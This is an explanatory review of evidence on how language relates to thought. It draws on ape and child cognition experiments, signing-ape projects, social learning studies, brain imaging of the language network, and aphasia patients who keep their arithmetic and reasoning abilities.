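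In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as judging quantities or working out which tool would reach a reward. Six were social, such as copying a demonstration or following someone's gaze.

Herrmann and colleagues expected the children to be ahead mainly on the social tasks. Their "cultural intelligence" hypothesis holds that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, and that children use these skills to acquire most of what later makes human thinking distinctive. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by about the same amount on both kinds of task. The table gives the share of correct responses overall and on a selection of the tasks.

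| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a hidden reward as it changes location | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Understanding cues to a reward's location | 84% | 63% | 65% |
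| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, and the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. None of the participants had seen these tests before. The apes lived with other apes in sanctuaries and a care centre, not isolated in laboratories. Nervousness doesn't explain their low social scores, because they were bolder than the children in a separate test of reactions to new people and objects, and boldness had no relation to social scores in any of the species.

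The results may still exaggerate the contrast between the two domains. Participants could score by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, which would tend to hide differences in physical skill. The overall social score also averages three scales, one of which is a single copying task with three trials. Without that task, the gap in social scores between children and chimpanzees would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20.

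The children had been talking for about a year, but this evidently hadn't put them ahead of chimpanzees in handling space, quantities and tools, which counts against the idea that language quickly improves every kind of thinking. But a year of conversation also gives a child practice in guessing what other people mean, so the experiment can't show whether the children's social skill led to their language or resulted from it. Herrmann and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts, since the children also did better on three physical tasks that required working out a cause before acting.

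### Building on a solution

A test of individual skill shows little about how groups improve on what they know. For the 2012 paper *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues built a puzzle box with three stages, each dependent on the one before. Pushing a door aside gave access to a poor reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide to the best. The rewards were carrot, then apple, then grapes for the animals, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

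The team gave the box to 35 three- and four-year-olds in eight groups, and 15 of the children reached the final stage within two and a half hours. Only one of 33 chimpanzees did so in 30 hours, and no capuchin monkey did in 53 hours. The researchers also trained one female in each of four other chimpanzee groups to solve the whole box, but having her to watch didn't greatly improve the others' performance.

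The children treated the box as a shared activity. They taught each other 23 times, always with words, such as telling another child which button to push. They copied each other's actions and gave away 215 of the rewards they had won. The researchers saw no animal deliberately teach another or voluntarily give away a reward. They also checked whether theft, bullying by dominant animals, indifference to low-ranking inventors or contentment with an easy reward had held the animals back, and found no support for any of these.

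Every child who reached the last stage had copied others a lot, been taught or received gifts. Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture depends on a package of teaching through speech, imitation and generosity. However, six of the 15 successful children had received no teaching, so spoken instruction was helpful but not essential. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner said the results didn't show that cumulative culture is entirely absent in chimpanzees, which can imitate and may teach nut-cracking.

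Dean and colleagues tested children only in groups. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) gave the same box to another 35 children, each working alone. Nine solved all three stages within 20 minutes, with nobody to copy. Being in a group seems mainly to have helped children get started. Twenty-seven of the children in groups reached at least the first stage, compared with 16 of those working alone, but in both studies about 56% of the children who got that far went on to finish.

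A quarter of the lone children did in 20 minutes what almost no chimpanzee did in 30 hours, which weakens the case that social learning explains the children's success. The children must have had some individual advantage. Language may have helped even the lone children, because the experimenter told each child that the box held three kinds of sticker, each better than the last. The chimpanzees could smell the better food through holes in the box, but nobody could tell them that it was possible to get it.

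### Sharing attention before speech

In joint attention, two people attend to the same thing and both know they are doing so together. Human infants begin to seek it at around nine to twelve months, usually before they say much. They hold up toys, look back and forth between an object and a parent's face, and point at things they don't seem to want, such as a passing dog.

In a 2004 experiment, the psychologist Ulf Liszkowski and colleagues varied how an adult reacted when twelve-month-olds pointed at something interesting. If the adult looked only at the object, or smiled only at the infant, the infants tended to point again. They were more satisfied when the adult looked at both and seemed interested. Apes that live with people also point, but almost always because they want something.

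The results from Herrmann and colleagues fit this pattern. Chimpanzees gestured for hidden food as well as children did, but were much worse at using a person's cues to find it. Chimpanzees do understand people to some extent. In earlier work, Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello, members of the same team, found that chimpanzees located hidden food more easily when a person reached for it as a competitor than when the person pointed to it helpfully. Chimpanzees may understand that someone wants the food but not expect anyone to offer information about it.

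Seed and Tomasello (2010) connect such uniquely human skills to the evolution of a cultural way of life. Cantlon and Piantadosi question whether the skills are unique. They list joint attention, imitation, teaching and helping among the abilities other primates have shown, and consider most of the differences matters of degree. Both views can be right if apes are capable of joint attention but seldom seek it.

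Even a difference in motivation could have large effects. A child who hears the word "dog" has to work out what the speaker is attending to, which is much easier if the child constantly checks what other people are attending to. If the urge to share attention comes before language, it could be the small change in infants' rewards that Byrnes's view allows for. The evidence isn't conclusive, because infants hear speech from birth and may learn some of their interest in other people's attention from it.

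Dogs pay attention to people but do not talk, so such attention is not enough for language. Herrmann and colleagues point out that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, presumably because people have bred them for thousands of years to live in human company.

### Teaching apes to use language

The obvious way to test the enabling claim is to teach an ape a language. In 1966, the psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a young chimpanzee called Washoe among people who used American Sign Language. She learned about 130 signs in four years and sometimes combined them. Her trainer Roger Fouts reported that she signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Washoe's adopted son Loulis reportedly learned several dozen signs from her and other chimpanzees. Francine Patterson began teaching the gorilla Koko in 1972 and eventually credited her with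 about 1,000 signs.

Herbert Terrace hoped to show that a chimpanzee could form sentences, and named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, after the linguist Noam Chomsky. Nim learned about 125 signs and produced thousands of combinations, some of which seemed to follow a regular order. When Terrace studied the videotapes, he found that Nim had often repeated part of what his teacher had just signed and had seldom begun an exchange. Nim's longer combinations usually repeated signs without adding information. In the longest, which had 16 signs, he repeatedly asked for an orange. In 1979, Terrace concluded that Nim had not produced sentences and that, on the available evidence, neither had the other signing apes.

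Cueing occurs when a trainer unwittingly gives the answer away. Around 1900, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but he was responding to tiny movements by people who knew when he should stop. The Gardners had guarded against cueing in their vocabulary tests by showing Washoe pictures that the people recording her signs couldn't see. The cueing criticism is therefore stronger against claims about sentences than against claims about single signs.

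Selective reporting is harder to rule out. When Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, she may have been inventing a name for it, or she may have been labeling the water and the bird separately. Deciding between these explanations would require a full record of her sign combinations, including the ones that made no sense. The evidence from Koko is weaker still, because Patterson did much of the interpreting, sometimes took apparent mistakes for jokes, and never published a complete record for others to check. Supporters of the ape projects replied that Nim had dozens of teachers and a lot of dull drilling, which might have discouraged any chimpanzee from conversing.

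Kanzi, a bonobo who worked with Sue Savage-Rumbaugh, provides the best evidence of comprehension. As an infant, he learned to use a keyboard of symbols by watching people try to teach his adoptive mother. In a comparison published in 1993, he responded correctly to about 72% of some 660 spoken requests, and a two-year-old girl to about 66%. Many requests were so unusual that he had probably not practised them, and in many trials he couldn't see the speaker. But Cantlon and Piantadosi note that he struggled with nouns joined by "and", such as "the ball and the shoe", and that his utterances were shorter on average than a two-year-old's.

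The chimpanzee Lana also learned a system of symbols. According to *Overlooked evidence for semantic compositionality and signal reduction in wild chimpanzees*, experiments with her showed that trained chimpanzees can understand and produce messages whose meaning depends on the combined parts. Apes can therefore learn words and simple combinations, but they don't go on, as children do, to learn thousands more words and ask what everything is called.

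The projects also produced some evidence that symbols improve an ape's thinking. Suppose an animal sees two identical cups and must then choose a pair of identical shoes over a shoe and a ball. The shoes look nothing like the cups, so the animal has to recognize that both pairs share the relation "same." Children under four generally succeed only if they have a word for the relation. Chimpanzees generally fail, but those that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" succeed. Cantlon and Piantadosi think a token reduces how much the animal has to keep in mind. A token can't be strictly necessary, since crows have passed versions of the task without one.

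This confirms the enabling claim on a small scale, because something language-like helped an animal to reason. But none of the apes acquired a full language, so nobody has seen what a full language would do for them. Their failure shows that the first minds transformed by language can't have been just like a chimpanzee's. Some earlier change must have made our ancestors able, or eager, to learn far more of a language than Nim did.

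### Neurons, memory and support cells

Larger brains could be that earlier change, but size alone is a poor guide to intelligence, since an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons instead. She turns brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, counts a sample and calculates the total. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. An African elephant's brain has about 257 billion, but fewer than 6 billion are in the cortex. She puts the chimpanzee's cortex at a little over 6 billion neurons and describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, which agrees with Cannell's view.

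On her account, the human advantage comes mainly from the number of cortical neurons, and cooking helped our ancestors get the energy those neurons use. Language would then be one of the things a large cortex makes possible. However, another team, using a different counting method, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice the human figure. Either the methods aren't comparable, or a huge number of cortical neurons is not enough for human-level intelligence. Having two or three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee also doesn't explain an enormous difference in achievement unless something multiplies the effect, as language and culture plausibly do.

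Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that a general increase in capacity can by itself explain much of the gap between human and animal intelligence. They cite large differences between humans and other primates on simple tasks with no obvious connection to language or social life. In a task that requires picking the odd object out of three, children aged three to five needed about 200 trials to get 90% right, while chimpanzees needed 2,208 and monkeys 3,508. People in one experiment learned more than 2,500 pictures in about five hours, whereas baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000.

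Cantlon and Piantadosi used a computer model to estimate how much memory a learner needs before it can discover rules. The model looks for the shortest program that would generate a sequence. For *abbabbabb*, "repeat *abb* three times" is a useful rule because it is shorter than the sequence. But for most very short sequences, no program is shorter than listing the items. In their model, a learner has to remember more than four or five items before there is much structure to discover. In a tapping task, baboons reliably remembered only three or four positions, while people remembered six, which puts the two species on roughly opposite sides of that threshold.

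Capacity and language are hard to separate in these experiments, however. A four-year-old who quickly picks out the odd object may know the word "different" and may have played similar games with adults. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute part of the children's speed to instruction. They also accept that language, once learned, increases capacity, because a single word can stand for a complicated idea. Someone who knows the word "aunt" doesn't have to think through a chain of parents and siblings each time.

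Their theory also has to explain why toddlers only did as well as chimpanzees on the physical tasks in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment. One possible answer is that those tasks had few trials and measured success rather than speed of learning. Another is that a two-year-old's capacity is far from mature. The puzzle-box results fit the theory better. Some chimpanzees and capuchins completed one or two stages but almost none completed three, as one would expect if longer sequences were too much for them.

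Mice learned better after receiving human glial cells, which suggests that the quality of brain cells may matter too. The groups of Maiken Nedergaard and Steven Goldman did the experiment, according to the review *Recent molecular approaches to understanding astrocyte function in vivo*, and published it in 2013 with Xiaoning Han as first author. *Human astrocytes* describes how the implanted cells spread through the newborn animals' cortex and hippocampus and became astrocytes, a type of support cell. They had the large size, complex shape and fast calcium signals typical of human astrocytes. Mice that received mouse cells instead did not learn better.

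Those mice had no language, so human cells can improve learning without it. But the enabling claim is about the difference between humans and other apes, and the experiment didn't include mice with chimpanzee cells. If chimpanzee cells would have worked just as well, the result reflects a difference between primates and rodents rather than anything specific to humans.

Later work gives another reason for caution: a change that helps mice learn can evidently cause serious disease in people. In *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice*, researchers implanted mice with human glia carrying a mutation that causes early-onset Alzheimer's disease in people. The mutation's effects were associated with better spatial learning in the mice, especially the males.

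### Learning what one could not invent

Until recently, many researchers believed that only humans could learn from others a skill they couldn't have worked out alone. Chimpanzee communities have traditions such as nut-cracking, but sceptics argued that apes never copy know-how and that each chimpanzee reinvents the technique, perhaps after others have drawn its attention to the nuts and stones.

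van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They installed a machine that released food if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open while putting the ball in, and pushed it shut. About 75 balls lay nearby at all times. In three months, not one chimpanzee worked the drawer mechanism, although both groups broke off the lid once and ate the peanuts inside.

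The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over 39 two-hour sessions, 14 of the other 64 chimpanzees learned the skill, all after watching it at least nine times. The order in which they learned was explained far better by who had watched whom than by each chimpanzee learning alone. Individuals varied a lot. Rachel succeeded after watching nine times and then did it 926 times, while Renate watched 406 times and never succeeded.

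Bumblebees can also learn from each other a behaviour that untrained colonies did not discover. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab before it could push a red one to reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. Training the demonstrators was difficult because bees wouldn't push the blue tab until the researchers temporarily put a reward under it. Five of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence from a demonstrator without receiving that extra reward.

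If bees can pass on a technique that none of them discovered, this ability doesn't require language or a large brain, and it can't by itself explain the human advantage. But in both experiments people devised the technique that the bees or chimpanzees passed on, and nobody saw the animals improve it.

The chimpanzee results also complicate the argument that poor copying holds animals back. Each trained female produced an average of seven new experts, so the skill was unlikely to die out soon. Wild chimpanzees may also give their young some help. Hernandez-Aguilar (2026), in *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours*, recorded 33 tool transfers in Senegal, mostly between mothers and offspring. After a transfer, the giver used tools less and the recipient used them more, excluding cases where one animal picked up a tool that another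 had abandoned. Hernandez-Aguilar considers this a type of teaching, although in many of the transfers the mother only let her offspring take the tool. Invention was the bottleneck in both experiments. Speech might help with that too, if people can discuss a half-working idea, but these studies didn't test it.

A society can have a language and still lose skills. Rising seas separated Tasmania from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Several thousand years later, bone tools disappeared from the island's archaeological record. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians, who numbered perhaps a few thousand, had a simpler toolkit than mainland peoples and apparently did not catch scaled fish. Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that the population had become too small to maintain difficult skills.

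In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but results vary, and occasionally someone surpasses that person. The expected change in average skill per generation is −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*), where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much copies vary, and *N* is the number of learners. Average skill therefore grows only if *N* is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is nine times β, for example, a society needs about 4,550 learners to avoid losing skill. If better teaching reduces α to eight times β, about 1,670 are enough. Language would help by reducing α, but a large, well-connected population could make up for poorer copying.

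Critics dispute almost every step in applying the model to Tasmania. Dwight Read argued that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on climate and the risk of going hungry than on population. Tasmanians may have given up fishing because seals, shellfish and land animals gave a better return, and stopped making bone tools because they no longer needed them. Records of what they owned are also incomplete. The model shows how a society with language could lose skills, but Tasmania is weak evidence that this happened.

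### Combining calls and combining ideas

The ability to combine meanings is often cited as a clear boundary between human language and animal communication. In a trivial combination, the meanings of the parts add up, so a "red car" is both red and a car. In a nontrivial combination, one part changes the meaning of the other, as "toy" does to "car" in "toy car". *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos* (Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend, 2025) reported both kinds in wild bonobos.

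Berthet spent five months in the Congolese forest making some 700 recordings of bonobos, and noted about 300 details of the context for each, such as whether the caller was feeding and how others reacted, according to Scientific American's *Bonobos' Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*. The researchers placed the calls on a statistical map, where calls from similar situations lay close together, and inferred meaning from position. If a combination's position couldn't be predicted from its separate calls, they took this as a sign that one call had modified the other.

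Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, found serious problems with the statistics. When they replaced the contextual details with random values, the method still produced significant results in 34.5% of simulations, and in 84.3% when they kept the original pattern of missing data. A sound test should produce them in about 5%. They also shuffled the labels on the real calls 10,000 times and rebuilt the map each time. About 26% of the shuffled maps separated the call types at least as well as the real one, so the real separation could easily be due to chance.

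The reanalysis removes the statistical support for the bonobo claim but doesn't show that bonobos can't combine calls. Each combination had only 5 to 18 recordings. Wartel and colleagues also tested whether the call types, including single calls, differ in context more than chance would predict, and detected no difference. It would be surprising if peeps, grunts and yelps all occurred in the same situations, so the data may be too noisy to reveal much.

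Animals may be able to combine ideas without combining calls. Dautriche, Buccola and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for compositionality in baboons (Papio papio)*, taught baboons to connect a blue patch with blue objects, and found that the baboons could also learn to connect it with everything that was not blue. The researchers interpret this as combining "not" with "blue". If they are right, at least one simple way of combining concepts came before language, and apes' lack of language isn't due to a complete inability to combine concepts.

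Other recent studies have also found reasoning abilities in animals without language. *New study finds monkeys and kids share same grasp of geometry* (Talker News, 2026) reported that baboons and macaques have the same geometric intuitions as young children. *Chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary were shown evidence* (Space Daily, 2026) reported that chimpanzees abandoned a choice when they saw stronger evidence against it. The more such abilities researchers find in animals without language, the less language is needed to explain an individual's basic reasoning. These findings don't weaken the transmission version of the enabling claim, because an animal that reasons well still has very few ways to tell others what it has concluded.

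### Several changes in one lineage

Even with better experiments, comparing humans with other animals can't fully isolate the effect of language. Our ancestors acquired language, larger brains, stronger motives to share and cooperate, and longer childhoods within the same few million years, and each probably encouraged the others. Chimpanzees differ from us in all of these respects, so any of them could explain why a chimpanzee fails a test that a child passes. Intermediate species such as *Homo erectus* might have shown which changes came first, but they are extinct, and we can learn little about their language or motives from skulls and stone tools.

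Even with only three candidate explanations (language, social motivation and brain size), a full comparison would need eight kinds of animal, one for each combination of traits present or absent. Only a few of these exist, and they fit imperfectly. Dogs have some of humans' social motivation but much smaller brains. Elephants and pilot whales have very large brains, but nobody knows how closely their social motives resemble ours. No known animal has full language without the other two traits.

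The most useful case that these comparisons lack would be a person with a human brain and human social motives but no language. Deaf people who grew up without access to a signed language come close, but they live among speakers and can copy what speakers do.

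## Brain damage and brain imaging in adults

A stroke can destroy most of an adult's language and leave much of the brain intact. Survivors show what a human mind can still do without language, and brain scans show whether healthy people use their language areas when they reason. This evidence bears mainly on the sufficiency claim, and less on the enabling claim, because adults who lose their language have already had decades to benefit from it.

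### Finding the language network

Researchers find a person's language network with a short scan called a language localiser. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova and colleagues (2020) had people lie in an MRI scanner and read sentences such as "Nobody could have predicted the earthquake in this part of the country" and equally long strings of pronounceable nonsense, with items like "bizby" and "acworrily". Each string had twelve items, each shown for 0.45 seconds. Participants pressed a button after every string, which helped keep them awake.

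According to Fedorenko and colleagues, the language areas respond most to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words and least to nonsense words, so the same areas seem to handle both vocabulary and grammar. Reading nonsense words serves as the control task, and subtracting the brain activity recorded during it removes most of what vision and attention contribute.

The exact location of the language areas varies from person to person. A spot in the left frontal lobe may belong to the language network in one person and to a neighbouring network for solving hard problems in another. If researchers line up 20 brains and average them, that spot will appear to respond to both sentences and arithmetic, even if no one has an area that does both. This may be why some older studies reported that calculation uses language areas.

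To avoid the problem, researchers start with broad zones in which most people in an earlier sample responded to sentences. They then select each new participant's own responsive areas within those zones, as *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* describes. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (2026) reports that six versions of the localiser, with different tasks for the reader, picked out highly consistent areas within each person. Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, sped up the words to 0.2 seconds each, which makes it practical to add the localiser to almost any experiment.

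### What the language areas do while people think

Two other networks have their own localisers. The multiple-demand network consists of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that respond to many kinds of difficult task. Researchers can find it by comparing brain activity when people remember eight positions on a small grid with activity when they remember four. The theory-of-mind network responds when people think about what others believe or want. Its localiser compares stories about someone's mistaken belief with stories about an inaccurate physical record, such as an out-of-date photograph. Both kinds of story use language and describe something false, but only the belief stories require the reader to think about a mind.

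The table summarises the findings that Fedorenko and her co-authors review. A dash marks a combination for which they give no specific result.

| Activity | Language network | Multiple-demand network | Theory-of-mind network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding or producing sentences | Strong response | Little or none | Little or none |
| Demanding memory and attention tasks | Little or none | Strong response | Little or none |
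| Arithmetic | Little or none | Strong response | – |
| Reading computer code | Little or none | Strong response | – |
| Working out what someone believes | Little or none | Little or none | Strong response |

The result for code is surprising, since programming languages have words and grammar and programmers read them. The language and theory-of-mind networks also respond differently when people follow a story or film. In *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, Paunov and colleagues (2022) found that the language network tracked linguistic material, while the theory-of-mind network tracked material about people's mental states.

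Logic is a harder test, because philosophers have often argued that a chain of reasoning is a chain of sentences. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned 29 adults, with at least 17 doing each task. In one task, participants saw one list of numbers change into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7]. They had to guess the rule and try it on new lists. For comparison, they also applied rules the researchers had already explained.

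Finding a rule raised the language network's signal by only 0.26 percentage points more than applying one did, whereas reading sentences raised it by 1.55 points more than reading nonsense did. The multiple-demand network responded strongly to finding rules. In a puzzle with geometric patterns, the harder problems also engaged the multiple-demand network but had no reliable effect on the language network.

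The participants also judged whether conclusions followed from premises. Some deductions were easy, such as "If it is raining, the street is wet. It is raining, so the street is wet." Others took more thought, such as concluding from the same rule that it isn't raining because the street isn't wet. The language areas responded to both kinds, since people had to read them, but no more strongly to the hard ones. Surprisingly, the multiple-demand network didn't respond more strongly to the hard ones either. A separate set of frontal and parietal areas did, so even reasoning isn't all done by a single module.

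This comparison would miss any contribution that the language areas make equally to easy and hard deductions, because subtracting the brain activity in one from the activity in the other removes it. Kean and colleagues also accept that the language areas might become active too briefly for this type of scan to detect.

Scans can also mislead in the other direction. In the 2021 study of nonverbal event semantics, pictures of events activated healthy people's language networks, though less than sentences about the same events did. Yet patients with severe aphasia could judge the pictures as well as healthy people could. Researchers therefore have to test people who have lost language to find out whether thinking requires it.

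### Calculating without grammar

Severe, lasting aphasia is rare because the language network is so spread out that a small injury within it usually causes no severe or lasting problem. The strongest studies therefore have very few participants.

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men at least three years after large injuries to the left side of the brain. None of them could reliably match a sentence like "The man killed the lion" to the correct picture when another picture showed the lion killing the man. Arithmetic has the same kind of structure, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers in different roles, and an expression in brackets resembles a clause inside another clause. If people relied on grammar to handle this structure in arithmetic, the men should have failed at these problems too.

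| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did what to whom, spoken sentences (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Who did what to whom, written sentences (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Subtraction with the numbers in either order (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Division with the numbers in either order (out of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Problems with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |
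| Ordinary multiplication (out of 20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Ordinary division (out of 20) | 19 | 11 | 16 |

The men made many mistakes on the bracket problems, but few came from ignoring the brackets. S.A. ignored them and worked from left to right four times, P.R. twice and S.O. once. The men could also keep producing numbers between 1 and 2, each bigger than the last. S.O. began by adding digits after the decimal point, then switched to raising the final digit and back again. So he evidently had a general idea of how to continue, although he couldn't produce a phrase in speech or writing.

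The men kept some vocabulary (each could match about 60 of 66 spoken words to pictures), so the results are stronger evidence about grammar than about words. But the men don't seem to have used number words to calculate. S.A. correctly converted only 46% of spoken numbers between 20 and 100 into digits, yet he still got 19 out of 20 in all four types of ordinary arithmetic.

But the men may not have calculated as well as they did before their injuries. S.O. had been a university professor with advanced mathematical skills, so his score of 11 out of 20 in division was probably a decline. He may have lost help that language used to give him, or his injury may have affected nearby areas that handle numbers. His scores therefore can't rule out Dove's view that language improves thinking without being essential to it.

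S.A. took part again two decades later, at 78, when Kean and colleagues tested him and another man, G.S., who was 50. Both still failed tests of grammar. S.A. worked out 19 of 25 number-list rules and G.S. 39 of 40. Neither score differed significantly from those of 40 healthy people. On a standard test of completing visual patterns, the two men scored 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages, roughly the top 1% and 4%. Scores this high make a large undetected loss of reasoning ability unlikely.

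These two cases can refute the claim that this sort of reasoning is impossible without working grammar, since one clear counterexample is enough. Two patients are too few to show what usually happens after severe aphasia. Neither man attempted the verbal deductions from the scanning experiment, since he would have had to understand the sentences first, so the evidence on pure deduction comes only from the scans.

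### Understanding beliefs without grammar

Thinking about other minds also appears to need grammar. The thought that Anna believes Ben has left contains one proposition inside another, just as the sentence does. *Communicating without a functioning language system* (Willems, Benn and colleagues, 2011) describes the theory that the sentence structure makes the thought possible.

Psychologists usually test this with false-belief tasks. Someone puts an object somewhere and leaves, and another person moves it. To predict where the first person will look, a participant has to keep that person's belief separate from the truth. In a second-order version, the participant has to work out what one person thinks another believes.

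In 2000 and 2001, Rosemary Varley and her colleagues reported two patients who could solve false-belief problems despite a severe loss of grammar. *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning* (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2006) described a third, known as PH. He had trouble with the constructions the theory depends on, in which one clause is inside another, but he made almost no mistakes on first-order problems and also succeeded at second-order ones.

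Patients can fail these tests for reasons other than a poor understanding of minds, so experimenters often include similar control problems without a false belief. Two other people with aphasia failed some of the control problems when the test involved a lot of language, but made no mistakes on them when the experimenters used videos.

### Larger groups of patients

Studies with more patients give less support to the idea that language and thought are separate. Baldo and colleagues gave 81 people who had had left-hemisphere strokes a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. Those with aphasia mastered an average of 2.6 of the six rules, compared with 4.4 for those without it. Patients with worse comprehension also tended to do worse at sorting. In a group of 60 patients who arranged pictures to tell a story, those with aphasia scored 35%, compared with 61% for those without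 it.

The strokes that caused aphasia also tended to be much bigger. In the picture study, injuries averaged 136 cubic centimetres in patients with aphasia and 32 in the others. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for size, but two injuries of the same size can still damage different networks. Kean and colleagues prefer this explanation because the language areas lie so close to other areas that a stroke often damages both.

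The study shows that reasoning often suffers when language does, but most of the 37 people with aphasia could still reason within the normal range. By the published norms, only five were significantly impaired at arranging the pictures, and seven at noticing what was missing from a picture, which takes less reasoning.

Experiments on healthy people provide another argument that language helps with reasoning. Repeating nonsense syllables during a reasoning task makes people worse at it, while tapping a rhythm impairs them much less. Baldo and colleagues infer that people use inner speech to reason. Kean and colleagues reply that in many such experiments, researchers didn't check that the two distractions were equally difficult. Repeating syllables also relies mainly on brain areas for hearing and producing speech, so it could interfere with reasoning without involving words or grammar.

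### Which injuries lower fluid intelligence

In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018) compared how damage to the two networks affects fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They studied 80 adults with long-standing brain injuries. They used each person's age and score on a reading test that brain damage affects relatively little to estimate how well that person would have done on two puzzle tests before the injury. The estimated loss was the difference between that score and the actual one.

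They couldn't scan the patients' brains before the injuries, so they used scans of healthy people, 63 for the multiple-demand network and 220 for the language network, to map the probability that each point in the brain belongs to each network. They then added up those probabilities over the injured area. For example, if an injury destroyed one cubic centimetre of tissue that belongs to the multiple-demand network in 40% of people, it counted as 0.4 cubic centimetres of damage to that network.

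Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network lost more fluid intelligence (a correlation of −0.30), but damage to the language network did not predict this loss (0.04). The patients also had to say as many words as possible beginning with a given letter. After the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence, damage to the language network predicted worse performance on this task (−0.28), and damage to the multiple-demand network did not (0.17).

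A correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in patients' losses. Woolgar and colleagues also excluded anyone with obvious aphasia, so their sample can't show what happens to fluid intelligence when language breaks down almost completely, as the cases of S.A. and G.S. can.

Later studies of brain injury broadly support the view that language isn't the basis of fluid intelligence. Haldin, Lœvenbruck and colleagues (2026), in *Structural correlates of aphasia severity, cognitive impairment, and outcome after stroke*, studied people who did have aphasia. Damage to the brain's language pathways was associated with more severe aphasia, and damage to executive control networks with problems in planning and control.

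*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* reports a study of 227 patients with injuries on one side of the brain. Only those with frontal injuries did worse on a difficult pattern test, and injuries on the right did more harm than injuries on the left. The language network is mostly on the left, so losing language is a poor explanation for the lower scores. The result also doesn't fully fit the theory that the multiple-demand network supports fluid intelligence, because that network extends into the parietal lobes.

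### When language survives and reasoning does not

Woolgar and colleagues left out people with aphasia, which made their study weaker evidence about language loss. But some of their patients could talk without obvious difficulty and had still lost much of their ability to solve problems. If intact language guaranteed this ability, damage to the multiple-demand network shouldn't have affected it so much.

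Fedorenko and her co-authors add examples from developmental and psychiatric conditions. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, often speak well despite an intellectual disability. Schizophrenia can disturb reasoning while leaving word meanings and grammar intact. The paper also cites Down syndrome, a weaker example because many people with it have considerable difficulty with grammar.

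Together with S.A. and G.S., these cases make a double dissociation, which shows that language depends on at least partly different systems from arithmetic and problem-solving. Patients who lost grammar and kept arithmetic would not be enough to show this, because arithmetic might survive more damage just by being easier. If that were the whole explanation, nobody would lose arithmetic or problem-solving before language, but some people do.

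The two halves of the argument don't cover exactly the same abilities. The aphasia studies tested arithmetic, finding rules and understanding beliefs, among other things, while the 80 patients with brain injuries did puzzles with shapes and letters. The tests overlap most on visual puzzles, which G.S. and S.A. solved very well and which patients with damage to the multiple-demand network found hard.

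### A tool for passing on knowledge

Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for any form of thought that researchers have tested, including planning, navigation and judging causes. They acknowledge that someone may yet find an exception. They also argue that languages have the features one would expect if people use them mainly to communicate.

For example, languages tend to keep words that depend on each other close together, which makes sentences easier to say and understand. Researchers can measure this by adding up the distances between these words. For one sentence about monkeys and bananas, the total is 13 in English word order and 15 in a Japanese-like order. In two word orders that languages rarely use, it is 20 and 22. In a study of 37 languages, words that depend on each other were closer together in actual sentences than in scrambled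 versions.

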